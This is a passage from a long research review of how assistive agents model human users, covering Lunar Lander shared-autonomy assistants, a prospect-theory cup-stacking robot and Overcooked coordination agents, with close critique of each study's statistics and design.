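where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In words, the assistant works out where the player expects the craft to be a moment from now, and picks the one of the six actions that will really bring it closest to there. (With fully deterministic physics the divergence is infinite unless the two predictions coincide, so in practice some ordinary measure of closeness has to stand in for it.)

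Suppose a player is falling and presses nothing, expecting the craft to speed up by 0.4 units. In the real game, it would speed up by 1 unit with the main engine off and 0 units with it on. Zero is closer to 0.4 than 1 is, so the assistant fires the engine.

The rule does not depend on where the player wants to land. Reddy and colleagues define intent as the next state the player is aiming for, which is much easier to guess than a goal. For the user who thinks the joystick is mirrored, the assistant would turn each left push into a right push without having to work out whether the user wants the mug or the bowl. Only the earlier step of fitting the user's beliefs requires knowing the rewards.

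If the player's beliefs are correct, the outcome they expect from an action has the same distribution as the real outcome. The divergence between the two is then zero, the lowest possible value, so the player's own action is always a best match. In the example, a player who correctly expects to speed up by 1 unit does so, and the engine stays off. An assistant that assumes the player's beliefs are correct therefore leaves every input unchanged, so playing without assistance is the same as playing with this method and the belief set to the real physics.

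In that narrow sense the study did change only the user model. But passing inputs straight through is about the least a noisy-rational assistant could do. One built like those for the robot arm would use the player's inputs to infer the landing site, help steer towards it, and override obvious slips. The matching rule carries out slips just as it does deliberate presses. No live player tried an assistant that inferred the landing site under a noisy-rational model, so the study can't show whether modelling players' beliefs beats the noisy-rational approach at its best. Another reviewer of the paper by Reddy and colleagues wanted a more principled way to combine wrong beliefs with ordinary errors.

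### Twelve players

Twelve people took part, with an average age of 24. Each had 9 to 18 practice rounds, then played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without, and the researchers balanced the order across participants. Those who started with assistance had no unassisted rounds yet from which to estimate their beliefs, so each person's assistant used beliefs fitted to the unassisted rounds of everyone who had come before. Afterwards the researchers fitted each person's own rounds separately and got the same beliefs.

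With assistance, people landed successfully more often (F(1,11) = 109.58) and crashed less often (F(1,11) = 126.33), with p below 0.0001 for both. The F values show how consistent the effect was, but not how many percentage points anyone gained, and the paper gives the success and crash rates only as plots. The average gain was about three times the spread in gains between players, and for crashes the ratio is so high that all twelve must have crashed less. Players still did not think they were avoiding crashes. Their agreement with "I didn't crash" rose from 1.17 to 3.00 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral.

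With assistance, players' agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Their agreement with "My actions were carried out" went from 4.83 to 5.50, which is not a significant change. Without assistance, the game had carried out every action as pressed, while with assistance it sometimes carried out a different one. Players also felt that they understood the physics better (6.00, up from 4.58), although the physics had not changed, and they enjoyed the game more. Having some of their inputs overridden made them feel that the craft did what they intended, whereas the faster assistant in the first robot-arm study had left people feeling less in control.

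The craft's average speed fell by 30 per cent, and players went from 18 actions per minute to 84. Reddy and colleagues think the faster switching between thrusters let people keep the craft stable.

### Slow physics or slow reactions

Game speed, the amount of time the physics advance at each step, mattered far more than the other six physics parameters to both the fit and the resulting assistance. Players' actions best fit a slower game than the one they were playing. An assistant that uses this fit will therefore keep choosing actions that change less per step than the player's own input would have, which slows the craft down.

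Slowing the craft could help even people whose beliefs about the physics are accurate. The recordings contain only states and button presses, so someone who knows exactly when to fire the engine but presses the button a fraction of a second late will look like someone playing correctly in a slower game. Reddy and colleagues raise a related possibility, that people might know the real physics but plan with a simpler model because the real one takes too much thought. A reviewer similarly asked whether errors in the grid experiments might come from having to choose in real time. The users in those experiments were simulated, so the question applies better to Lunar Lander.

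Some of the best evidence that lateness alone could cause frequent crashes comes from a paper the same researchers wrote earlier that year, *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018), which tested simulated pilots in Lunar Lander. The unhandicapped pilot landed 72 per cent of the time and crashed 3 per cent of the time. A laggy version, forced at each step to repeat its last action with a probability of 85 per cent, landed 15 per cent of the time and crashed 75 per cent. It had no false beliefs, and at 50 steps a second it still got a fresh choice about every 0.13 seconds, which is quicker than most people can react. A third pilot, which took a random action 30 per cent of the time, landed 15 per cent of the time and crashed 70 per cent. So frequent crashes in this game don't show that a pilot has wrong beliefs, or even that it makes systematic errors.

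Everyone's play gave the same fitted belief, perhaps because people share a misconception, like neglecting inertia, or perhaps because the game is too fast for people to control well. I would expect a false belief to weaken over 45 rounds of contrary evidence, though misconceptions about motion can be stubborn. The method also assumes that beliefs stay fixed.

A direct check would be to fit beliefs to the laggy pilot, whose beliefs are correct by design. If the fit produced a slow game for that pilot too, the slow game fitted to people would be weak evidence of what they believe. A second check would be to give people an assistant that damps the craft by a fixed amount, regardless of what they believe.

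### A copilot with no model of the player

The simulated pilots came from a project that comes close to this second check. Reddy and colleagues used reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by reward) to train an assistant they call a copilot. The copilot has no explicit model of how people choose actions and no list of goals. It receives the state of the craft and the player's current input, but not the position of the flags, and learns a value Q for each action. Part of its reward penalises speed and tilt, whatever the destination. The rest comes at the end of a round and depends on whether the craft landed in the right place.

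Always taking the action with the highest value would leave the player with nothing to do. The copilot instead allows every action that satisfies

Q(s, a) − Q_min ≥ (1 − α) · (Q_max − Q_min)

and carries out whichever of these is most like the player's input. Here α is the tolerance for poor inputs. At α = 1 the player's choice always stands, and at α = 0 the copilot insists on the best action. The study used 0.6. If the six actions ranged in value from 0 to 10, a press worth 5 would go through, while a press worth 3 would give way to the most similar action worth at least 4. Whenever the player pressed nothing, α dropped to 0 and the copilot flew by itself.

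Twelve people played 30 rounds with the copilot and 30 without, again in balanced order. The copilot had first trained alone and then continued to learn from each person's play. With the copilot, players succeeded more often (F(1,11) = 165.0) and crashed less often (F(1,11) = 259.99). Each player with a copilot also landed in the right place more often than the copilot did alone, so the players' inputs gave it useful information. However, the teams crashed more often than the copilot did alone.

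These F values are higher than those of the belief-based assistant, but they don't show that the copilot is better, because the players were different, the researchers had strengthened the craft's legs so that it survived harder landings, and the copilot learned from the outcome of every round. The result does show that an assistant can produce large and consistent gains in this game without a model of the player's beliefs.

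The two assistants also changed the flying in similar ways. People switched between actions faster with the copilot, and some felt that it stabilised the craft too aggressively and slowed the descent. In the survey reported in Reddy's doctoral thesis, *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (2022), players gave the copilot 6.17 out of 7 for helping them avoid crashes but only 3.92 for helping them land before time ran out. They leaned slightly towards calling it too aggressive (4.67), but most still preferred playing with it (6.17). Since both assistants had these effects, slower flight and quicker switching aren't evidence that an assistant has inferred what players believe.

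The closest thing to a trial of noisy-rational goal inference in this game involved no people. Reddy and colleagues gave one version of the copilot the landing site that a noisy-rational model inferred from the laggy pilot's inputs. This version did better than one that received only the raw inputs and one that used a neural network to predict the site. They concluded that designers should use a user model if they have one that is roughly correct. The laggy pilot was close enough to optimal for the inference to work. We don't know whether human players are too, and a test with people would have done much to answer that.

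The copilot also worked outside the game, in a trial where four people landed a real quadrotor drone on a pad while pointing its camera at a chosen object. The copilot was given the location of the pad but not the person's choice of object. People turned the drone to face the object, then took their hands off the keys and let the copilot land. Success rates rose significantly, though Reddy and colleagues call the evidence mainly anecdotal. The copilot needed no theory of the user's mistakes because it took over the landing, which people found hard.

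Most later assistants for Lunar Lander also lack a model of the user's beliefs. Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, objected that the earlier copilot needs feedback from the user after every round and fresh training for every task. Their copilot makes the smallest correction to the player's input that it can while still avoiding crashes. It improved people's landings significantly without any information about the goal. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024), eight people reached the landing site 14 per cent of the time alone and 68.2 per cent of the time with a copilot, and they preferred a version that intervened selectively. The game versions and players differed, so these numbers can't fill in the missing rates from 2018, but they suggest that any competent stabiliser has a lot of room to improve on unassisted play.

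### Changing only what the player sees

A later experiment in Reddy's thesis avoided the problem of slowing because the assistant never touched the controls. Players had to keep the lander level as it came down, and a line on the screen showed its tilt. The assistant could only rotate this line. From each person's play, it estimated how they translated the line's angle into a belief about the craft's angle, using an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers. It then displayed whatever angle would lead that person to the correct belief. It found that people underestimated the tilt, so it exaggerated the line's angle by a different amount for each player.

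The twelve participants kept the craft more level with the altered line (F(1,11) = 6.30, p < 0.05). Relative to the variation between players, the effect was about a quarter the size of that of the 2018 belief-based assistant. The unassisted rounds always came first, since the assistant had to learn from them, so practice could account for some of the improvement. Reddy argues against this explanation because performance stayed flat during the unassisted rounds and improved sharply when the assistance began. Participants said they could tell more easily when the craft was tilted, but hardly felt any better at straightening it in time (4.42 against 4.58).

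The controls responded exactly as before, so the improvement must have come from what people saw. This is better evidence for the role of perception than the 2018 study offers for beliefs about physics, but it is not conclusive. Reddy acknowledges that the experiments can't show whether more accurate beliefs caused the gains, because nobody could measure what the players believed. An exaggerated tilt is also easier to notice, so it might prompt a quicker reaction from someone who had already been reading the line correctly.

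## People choosing under risk: driving and cup stacking

The Lunar Lander studies left open whether an assistant that assumes noisy-rational users does worse than one that models their mistakes. Kwon and colleagues made that comparison with a robot arm that helped people stack cups. One version of the robot assumed a noisy-rational partner, and the other allowed for the ways people misjudge risk.

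Choices under risk are a good place to look for systematic errors because psychologists have studied such errors for decades. In *Prospect theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) described a certainty effect, in which people give too little weight to probable outcomes compared with certain ones. Kwon and colleagues illustrate it with a choice between $100 for sure and an 80 per cent chance of $130. The gamble is worth $104 on average, but people tend to take the $100.

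The noisy-rational model cannot predict that most people take the sure $100. The risky option's value is higher by 4, so the model's probability of choosing the $100 is 1 / (1 + exp(4β)). That is 50 per cent at β = 0, 40 per cent at β = 0.1, and close to zero at β = 1. Tuning β can account for some biases, but no β puts the safe choice above 50 per cent, so the best fit to people who mostly take the $100 is β = 0.

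### Perceived money and perceived odds

Kwon and colleagues based their risk-aware model on cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman (1992) developed from their earlier work. In this theory, a payoff x has the perceived value

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ · (−x)^α for losses

When α is below 1, each extra dollar counts for a little less than the one before. When λ is above 1, losing an amount hurts more than gaining it pleases. (Kwon and colleagues let losses have their own exponent.) A probability p of a gain gets the weight

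w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ is below 1, people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. The same curve applies to losses, with a separate parameter, δ.

The theory is "cumulative" because it applies w to the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome, rather than to each outcome separately. In the example, the $130 gets the weight w(0.8), and winning nothing gets the remainder, 1 − w(0.8). The action's perceived value is the sum of each perceived payoff times its weight, and it replaces Q in the Boltzmann formula.

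Tversky and Kahneman estimated the parameters from 25 graduate students, who spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts. The median estimates were 0.88 for α, 2.25 for λ, 0.61 for γ and 0.69 for δ.

With these numbers, the sure $100 has a perceived value of 100^0.88, or 57.5. The $130 has a perceived value of 72.5, but its 80 per cent chance counts as only 0.61, so the gamble comes to 44.0. The safe choice is now ahead by 13.5, and at β = 0.1 the model gives it a probability of 79 per cent. Most of this shift comes from the distorted odds. If α were the only change, the gamble would still be slightly ahead, at 58.0 to 57.5.

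In prospect theory, whether people take a risk depends on whether they face a gain or a loss and on how likely it is. The students Tversky and Kahneman tested were cautious about gains with a probability of one half or more, but they gambled on gains with a probability of a tenth or less. With losses they did the reverse, gambling to avoid a likely loss and paying to avoid an unlikely one. All four tendencies appeared in 22 of the 25 students.

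### Stopping at a yellow light

Kwon and colleagues first compared the two models in an online survey of 30 people in the United States. Respondents imagined returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. If they accelerated and the light turned red, they would get a $500 ticket. If they stopped, they would return the car late and pay a fine. The survey did not involve a self-driving car, but one waiting to turn left across their path would need to predict this choice.

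The light turned red either 95 per cent of the time, which made stopping the better choice, or 5 per cent of the time, which made accelerating better. Respondents sometimes read the exact probability, sometimes read what had happened to earlier drivers (the light had turned red for 19 of 380 cars), and sometimes got no figures at all. They answered once with an eight-second limit and once without.

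Most people stopped, whatever the odds. In the eight conditions where respondents had some information about the odds, between 55 and 80 per cent stopped, according to a 2021 version of the paper by Kwon and colleagues. With 30 respondents, the lower end of that range is hard to distinguish from an even split. But when one option was much better than the other, people picked the better one 93 per cent of the time. The noisy-rational model therefore had trouble only where the options were close.

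Prospect theory could explain why drivers stop when the light will probably stay yellow. Under its median parameters, people treat a 5 per cent chance of a loss as if it were 11 per cent. A driver would then accept a late fine of up to about $41 to avoid a ticket with an expected cost of $25. Whether this explains the survey results depends on the size of the late fine, which the paper does not give.

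Respondents may have chosen to stop without distorting the odds. Real drivers also stop because running a red light is dangerous, and the respondents may have answered as they would on the road. A noisy-rational model whose reward included the danger of a crash could also predict that they would stop.

Kwon and colleagues scored each model by how far its predicted split between stopping and accelerating was from the actual split, using the logarithm of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where lower is better. The risk-aware model averaged −5.7 and the noisy-rational model −3.3. The models did equally well when the light usually turned red, and the whole difference came from the conditions in which it rarely did.

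This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers scored each model on the same choices they had fitted it to. The risk-aware model also has six adjustable numbers, while the noisy-rational model has one. With two options, the extra numbers let it match almost any split of choices between them. Kwon and colleagues showed that the risk-aware model also fitted invented drivers who sped towards a light that would almost certainly turn red.

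The reported significance (p < 0.001) doesn't show that the result would hold for other people, because the test's sample was 30 computer-drawn settings of each model's parameters per condition, not 30 people. Drawing more settings would have made the p-value smaller even if no one else had answered the survey.

An experiment in the paper's appendix tests prediction more fairly. Seventeen people each played two maze games in which they chose between routes with different rewards. Each maze had two versions, and players knew only that they had a 95 per cent chance of being in one and a 5 per cent chance of being in the other. The researchers fitted both models to each person's route through one maze and used them to predict that person's route through the other. The risk-aware model predicted better (p < 0.05), although it had more parameters and so could overfit more easily.

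The choices also fit prospect theory's distinctive pattern. Twelve of the 17 players gave up a certain 2 points for a 5 per cent chance of 25, which is worth only 1.25 on average. Fifteen chose a safe gain of about 0.9 points over a route that usually gained 1.6 but had a 5 per cent chance of losing 8.4, although the riskier route was worth slightly more on average. With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, the theory predicts both majority choices. Assuming only that people are cautious would wrongly predict that most players would keep the certain 2 points.

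### Reaching for the right cup

In the main experiment, a person and a Fetch robot arm stood on opposite sides of a table with five cups on it and built a tower together. They could build a stable tower, which never fell and earned 20 points, or an unstable one, which took less work and earned 105 points if it stood, but collapsed 80 per cent of the time. A collapsed tower earned nothing, according to a blog post from the Stanford AI Lab, so the unstable tower was worth 21 points on average, one more than the stable tower.

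The researchers first asked 50 people online which tower they would build. They saw the point values but had to work out the odds from videos, in which all five stable towers stood and four of the five unstable ones fell. Most of them (84 per cent) chose the stable tower. The noisy-rational model's fit scored −1.3, roughly what a coin toss would get, while the risk-aware model's scored −8.7. These scores are open to the same objections as those from the driving survey.

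Ten people from Stanford then worked with the real robot, six of whom had used it before. Kwon and colleagues asked them to earn as many points as they could. Each person first built ten practice towers, which taught them how often each kind fell. The robot used the noisy-rational model for five of these and the risk-aware model for the other five, in random order. Each person then built one recorded tower with each version, and half of them started with the noisy-rational one.

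The robot knew where the cups were and how to stack them, but not which tower its partner planned to build. With the noisy-rational model, it predicted the unstable tower and reached for the nearer cup. But people built the stable tower in 75 per cent of trials, so the person and the robot often reached for the same cup, and the robot had to back off and plan a new movement. With the risk-aware model, it predicted the stable tower and picked up a cup that would help build it.

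People finished sooner with the risk-aware robot (t(9) = 2.89, p < 0.05). The paper shows the times only in a chart, but the t value implies that the average saving was about 0.9 times the standard deviation of participants' savings. That is large relative to the variation between people, but the estimate is rough because there were only ten participants.

The robot's hand also travelled a shorter distance (t(9) = 2.24). Kwon and colleagues used this distance to measure safety, since the robot moved further when it had to get out of someone's way. It measures interference indirectly and gives little information about the risk of injury. They report the difference as significant at the 5 per cent level, but it falls just short on the usual two-sided test, which requires a t of 2.26 with ten people.

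In the survey afterwards, participants rated the risk-aware robot as more efficient (t(9) = 3.01, p < 0.05). They also tended to prefer working with it, but this difference was not quite significant (t(9) = 2.09, p < 0.07). They gave it higher ratings for how much they enjoyed the work, how well it understood them and how well it predicted their choices, but none of these differences was significant. One person complained that the noisy-rational robot "tried to pick up the cup I wanted to grab".

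This is still the most direct evidence that the noisy-rational assumption can make a robot a worse partner. The lab result also doesn't depend on the doubtful fit scores, because it is based on what people did with each robot.

### A difference of one point

It is less clear that prospect theory was responsible. The robot's user model only had to predict which of two towers the person would build, and any method that predicted the stable tower would have sent the robot to the same cup. A learned user model could have made that prediction by counting the answers of the 50 people online.

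Prospect theory with its published parameters predicts the wrong tower. Under Tversky and Kahneman's medians, the stable tower has a perceived value of 14.0 and the unstable one 15.7, because the unstable tower's 20 per cent chance of standing is weighted as 26 per cent. A robot that used these numbers would have prepared for the unstable tower, just as the noisy-rational one did. The students in Tversky and Kahneman's study were not especially cautious about such bets either; their median price for a 25 per cent chance of $100 was exactly $25. The risk-aware robot did well because Kwon and colleagues fitted its parameters to people's choices.

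Something about the task made people more cautious than those students. They may have disliked watching a tower fall, regardless of how it affected their score. They also learned the odds from videos or practice, and Tversky and Kahneman warn that people may weigh uncertain events differently from events with stated probabilities.

A much smaller change to the noisy-rational model would also have predicted the preference for the stable tower. Suppose people judge the odds correctly, but their satisfaction grows slightly more slowly than their points, as x^α. A Boltzmann model with this one extra number predicts that they will prefer the stable tower if α is below 0.97. The same explanation works for the choice between $100 and $130 if α is below 0.85. The lab study therefore shows that a robot should not assume people's satisfaction is proportional to their points, but it can't show that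 people distort probabilities.

Kwon and colleagues deliberately made the towers close in value because they had concluded that people's departures from the best choice matter most when expected rewards are close. That makes the task a good test of whether the model can fail, but a poor guide to how often it fails in ordinary use. The failure still does harm when the difference in value is small. A person who chose the stable tower gave up one point on average, but the robot's wrong prediction slowed the pair down, and a collision over a cup takes just as long to sort out however close the towers are in value.

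A wrong expectation would probably do less harm if the robot watched its partner's hand before committing to a move. The robot arms that helped joystick users kept updating their guess from the person's inputs, so a poor starting guess quickly lost influence. In the cup task, the person and the robot moved at the same time, so the robot had to rely on what it expected the person to do.

Nobody in the driving survey paid a fine, and the cup builders earned points. Tversky and Kahneman paid their students a flat fee whatever they chose, and defended this by citing experiments in which real payoffs made little difference. In one of them, Kachelmeier and Shehata let students in Beijing earn about three times their normal monthly income in a single session. Even with the largest prizes, the students valued a 5 per cent chance of winning at three times its expected value, so people also distort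 odds when the money is real.

The same experiment found little caution about gains with moderate or high probabilities, which the $100 example depends on. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to the method, since people ask more for a bet they are selling than they would accept in a direct choice. These findings don't establish how people would behave at a real traffic light, where a mistake could injure someone.

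### Later tests

No published study appears to have repeated the cup-stacking comparison or tried a risk-aware robot outside the laboratory. The nearest follow-ups come from Mason Smith and Wenlong Zhang at Arizona State University. In *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind* (2025), they built an agent that works out its partner's attitude to risk during play. It coordinated better than an agent that assumed a rational partner, but all the partners were simulated.

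They also ran an experiment with real people, which they summarise in a volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*. Each of 38 participants played seven pursuit games with a robot that assumed they were either risk-averse or risk-seeking. When the robot's assumption was wrong, teams scored less, completed fewer tasks and took longer. People also trusted the robot less, and their trust declined as they played.

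This shows that a risk-aware robot can do harm if it misjudges its partner. No noisy-rational robot took part, so it doesn't show whether one would have done better or worse. Smith and Zhang created the risk attitudes by telling some players to expect a high chance of a large penalty and others a low chance of a small one. That changes what people believe about the game more than how they feel about risk, so the cautious players were somewhat like Lunar Lander players who misjudge the physics. Even with these instructions, Smith and Zhang had to exclude eight people who did not behave as intended.

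A robot can't avoid the problem by assuming that everyone is cautious. Researchers at UC San Diego had people navigate a crowded virtual supermarket where some shoppers had COVID. Participants earned a reward for reaching their goal quickly, and they pursued that certain reward and gave little weight to the risk of infection.

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, studied how people respond to risk when they and a robot hold the same handle. In each trial, the robot either pushed the handle towards a target or shoved it sideways. A screen showed the probability of a shove, from 10 to 90 per cent, and the ten participants could relax or brace against one in advance. Five braced more often as a shove became more likely, and the other five braced almost regardless of the probability.

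Prospect theory fitted their choices about as well as logistic regression, a standard statistical curve for yes-or-no outcomes. Lin and colleagues treat the regression as a purely data-driven alternative, but in this task it has the same form as a noisy-rational model. If a success is worth 1, a failure −1 and the effort of bracing costs C, then bracing beats relaxing by 2p − C, where p is the true probability of a shove. The Boltzmann rule gives

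P(brace) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (2p − C)))

which is a logistic curve in p. The pilot therefore compared prospect theory with a noisy-rational model that has a personal cost of effort, and neither clearly won. The fitted curves for the five people who responded to the odds cross 50 per cent when the chance of a shove is between 48 and 57 per cent, which corresponds to a C of about 1.

Prospect theory's weighting parameters also changed a lot when Lin and colleagues started the fitting from different values, so the pilot can't establish how its participants perceived the odds. Someone who perceived the odds accurately could also choose to brace every time, because bracing took only effort in this task and was the best policy for anyone who didn't much mind that effort. One participant gave a different reason: "I trust myself more than the robot, so I always compensate in advance".

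## Overcooked with live players

The robot in the cup-stacking study had to predict a single choice between two towers, but an agent playing the cooking game Overcooked has to anticipate its partner's next move many times a minute. Both players know how the game awards points, so the agent usually has no hidden goal to infer. It does need to predict how the partner will pursue the goal, including which pot they will fill, which way they will walk around a counter, and how often they will make mistakes.

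Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built the simplified version of Overcooked that later studies rely on. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and take it to the serving area, which earns the team 20 points. At each step, a player can move in one of four directions, stay still, or interact with whatever is in front of them, for example by picking up an onion.

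The game has five standard kitchens. Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily bump into each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, one cook is better placed to fill the pots and the other to deliver soup. Coordination Ring is a narrow loop, so the cooks have to agree on a direction. In Forced Coordination, the cooks can't collide, but neither can make and serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, the fastest method is to pass onions across a central counter instead of carrying them round it, but many players don't think of this.

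### Why a partner's mistakes cost more in cooperation

Carroll and colleagues use a small payoff tree to explain why self-play works in competitive games such as Go but not in cooperative ones. In the competitive tree, the agent moves first and its opponent second. The agent expects a perfect opponent, so it goes right, where it can count on 3 points. A mistake by the opponent can only help the agent, which gets 7 points if the opponent blunders.

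In the cooperative tree, both players want the same points. The agent assumes its partner will play perfectly, so it goes left, where the partner can pick the outcome worth 8. If the partner blunders, they both get 1, the worst outcome in the tree.

An agent that expected a noisy-rational partner would weigh that risk. Suppose going right guaranteed 6 points (a number invented for this example). The partner's mistake on the left loses 7 points, so the Boltzmann model gives it a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(7β)). At β = 0.2 that probability is 20 per cent and going left is worth 6.6 points on average, so the agent still goes left. At β = 0.1 the probability is 33 per cent and going left is worth 5.7, so the agent goes right.

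Self-play makes a different assumption from either of these. The agent expects a partner with its own habits, including habits that are no better than the alternatives. If both directions round a loop are equally short, a Boltzmann model gives them equal probability, whereas a self-play agent may have learned to expect only one. When self-play agents do badly with people, that is therefore no evidence against the noisy-rational model. (How well the Boltzmann model predicts Overcooked players is a separate question, which Laidlaw and Dragan tested.)

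### Training with a cloned player

Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing online and kept about 16 recordings for each kitchen, each around 1,200 steps long. They discarded games in which a pair scored less than roughly what one person could manage alone, so the recordings represent fairly competent players. They split the recordings in half and used behaviour cloning to train a model of human play on each half. They trained their agent with one model and used the other as the human proxy in tests, so that the agent would not be tested with its training partner.

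The clones were crude models that chose each action based on 64 hand-picked features of the kitchen, such as the position of the nearest onion, and took a random action whenever they had been stuck in one place for three steps. In the first three kitchens, most clones paired with copies of themselves scored about as well as an average person, but they did much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

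The human-aware agent trained by reinforcement learning, first with copies of itself and then increasingly with the clone. Its two main rivals were an agent trained by self-play alone and one trained by population-based training, in which several agents play with one another and the program repeatedly replaces the worst with altered copies of the best. When paired with the human proxy, both rivals struggled to match a clone that only imitated people, and the human-aware agent did much better.

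Carroll and colleagues also tested a planning program that assumes the partner will carry out the best joint plan, and replans whenever the partner does something else. This is close to the noisy-rational model with a very large β. In the two kitchens where the planner was fast enough to run, its score dropped sharply when it played with the proxy, largely because its plans assumed efficient movement and the proxy was much slower. A planner given an exact model of the proxy's behaviour did well. But a planner that used the other clone as its user model got stuck in loops and could do much worse, even though both clones came from the same kind of recordings. So relying completely on a learned user model can also lead an agent astray. None of the planners was tested with live players.

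The researchers recruited 60 participants for the live study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person played all five kitchens with only one of the three learning agents. The type of agent significantly affected the score (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < 0.01), and the human-aware agent beat both self-play (p = 0.01) and population-based training (p < 0.01). It was ahead in three kitchens and roughly level with the better of the other two agents in the rest. In some cases, a person and the human-aware agent outscored two people playing together.

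Judging by the F value, the type of agent had a modest effect, accounting for about 5 per cent of the variation in scores that remained after allowing for the kitchen and the starting position. The p-values may be too low, because the test used 224 degrees of freedom, far too many for 60 people. The analysis seems to have treated each person's games as independent, although someone who plays badly in one kitchen will probably play badly in the next.

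### Waiting at the pot

Carroll and colleagues speculate about what went wrong with the self-play agents. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent had learned to use only the top pot, while people used both. It would wait for the human to collect a soup from the top pot while the human was busy filling the bottom one. The human-aware agent used either pot, depending on the situation.

In Coordination Ring, both rival agents relied on players moving in one direction for any given part of the job. People had no such preference, so they often collided with the agent repeatedly until they gave way. The human-aware agent kept to the shorter path when carrying a plate to a finished soup, even with a person in the way, but tended to adapt to the person's route when carrying onions.

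The self-play and population-trained agents contain no explicit user model, but each has learned to play with partners like itself, so its own policy can serve as a prediction of what a partner will do. Carroll and colleagues used cross-entropy to score how well the agents and the clones predicted people in the live games. Both agents did badly, and the clones did reasonably well. That fits the game results, although the clone was a poor model in exactly the two kitchens where the human-aware agent had no clear lead.

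The human-aware agent's advantage was smaller with people than with the proxy, probably because people learn. In Cramped Room, both rivals always carried soup out by the same route, even when someone was standing in the way. People could work this out and keep clear, but the proxy could not. This learning helps agents with odd habits most, since people have more to learn about them. The human-aware agent could not take advantage of people's learning, because the clone it trained with never changed its behaviour. But people don't always gain from adapting. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, pairs of people improved from game to game, unlike teams of one person and an AI.

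### Variety or human likeness?

Carroll and colleagues raised another possible explanation for their result. A clone behaves more randomly than a self-play agent, so an agent trained with a clone encounters a wider range of situations. That variety might have helped, whether or not the clone resembled people. They thought this unlikely, because population-based training should also provide variety and a planner can handle any situation, yet both had the same trouble. They accepted that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance. Their population was also a weak test of the idea, since replacing the worst members with copies of the best tends to keep the members similar.

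In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse and colleagues (2021) tested agents directly with live players. They trained one agent with a population of self-play agents at different stages of skill, a method they call fictitious co-play. It scored significantly higher with the players than agents from self-play and population training, and also higher than one trained with a behaviour-cloned human model. The players strongly preferred it to all the other agents.

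So an agent can learn to play well with people without any human data, and do better than one trained with an imitation of them. This makes the variety explanation much more plausible, but it doesn't show that resemblance to people is useless, because a clone is one fixed player and lacks some of the variety that real people would provide. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) measured the share of onions and the share of deliveries that each player handled. People in the original recordings divided the work in many ways, while the clones trained on those recordings covered only a narrow part of that range.

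*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) better separates the effect of human data from the effect of varied partners. Its method, GAMMA, trains a network on recordings of play, then uses it to generate a wide range of partners. The recordings can come from simulated agents, people, or both. When both are used, the human data adjusts a network already trained on simulated play. In the live study, each person played with nine agents in random order, in two of the more complex kitchens. GAMMA improved cooperation with people whether the recordings came from simulations or humans. Human data can therefore supply varied partners too, as long as the method doesn't reduce everyone to one average player.

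The live studies described here compare ways of preparing an agent to play with unfamiliar partners, but none included an agent that assumed a noisy-rational (Boltzmann) partner.

### Partners who prefer tomatoes

Agents in a fictitious co-play population differ in skill and habits, but they all try to maximise the official score. Yu and colleagues argue that people often don't. They added kitchens with tomatoes, including one called Distant Tomato, where cooks can make onion soup or tomato soup but a mixture earns nothing. The tomatoes are far away, so onion soup is the better choice, and every partner in the co-play population learned to cook only that. An agent trained with them had never seen anyone fetch a tomato, so when a person did, it added onions to the pot and ruined the soup.

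Their method, hidden-utility self-play, gives each simulated partner a private reward:

R_w = w₁ · (onions picked up) + w₂ · (onions put in the pot) + w₃ · (soups delivered) + …

The program draws each weight at random from a short list, such as −10, 0 and 10. One partner may be rewarded for putting onions in pots and penalised for delivering soup, while another is penalised for touching onions at all. Each partner learns to maximise its private reward while a companion learns to maximise the official score. Yu and colleagues trained 36 such partners and kept the 18 that behaved most differently. They then trained the final agent with those 18 and 18 ordinary partners.

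This resembles the noisy-rational approach in that each partner acts sensibly for its own reward, and the agent must act without knowing that reward. But the agent still maximises the official score, rather than trying to maximise what the person wants, as it would in an assistance game. It helps someone make tomato soup only because ruining the soup would score nothing.

Yu and colleagues prove that any fixed way of playing is optimal for some private reward. This is little evidence that the method will work in practice, because every policy is optimal for a player whose private reward is always zero. The method works only if the designers choose events and weights that produce partners who behave somewhat like people, so it still depends on human judgement even though it uses no human data in training.

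Sixty volunteers took part in the live study, 12 in each of five kitchens, and over 90 per cent had never played Overcooked. They first played freely with four agents and ranked them, then played 24 games for the highest score they could get. The three rival agents had all trained with varied partners who pursued the official score. All four agents had a pool of 36 partners and the same amount of training, so the study is a fairly clean test of which kind of variety among training partners helps.

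In the two simpler onion kitchens, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, all four agents scored about the same. In Counter Circuit, the new agent averaged over 155 points and the best rival about 135, a difference of one soup per game. The new agent also passed onions over the counter most often. Its lead was largest in Many Orders, a kitchen with three pots, where it averaged 383 points and the rivals 317 to 324. It collected 5.6 soups per game from the middle pot, which the rivals largely ignored, collecting only one or two.

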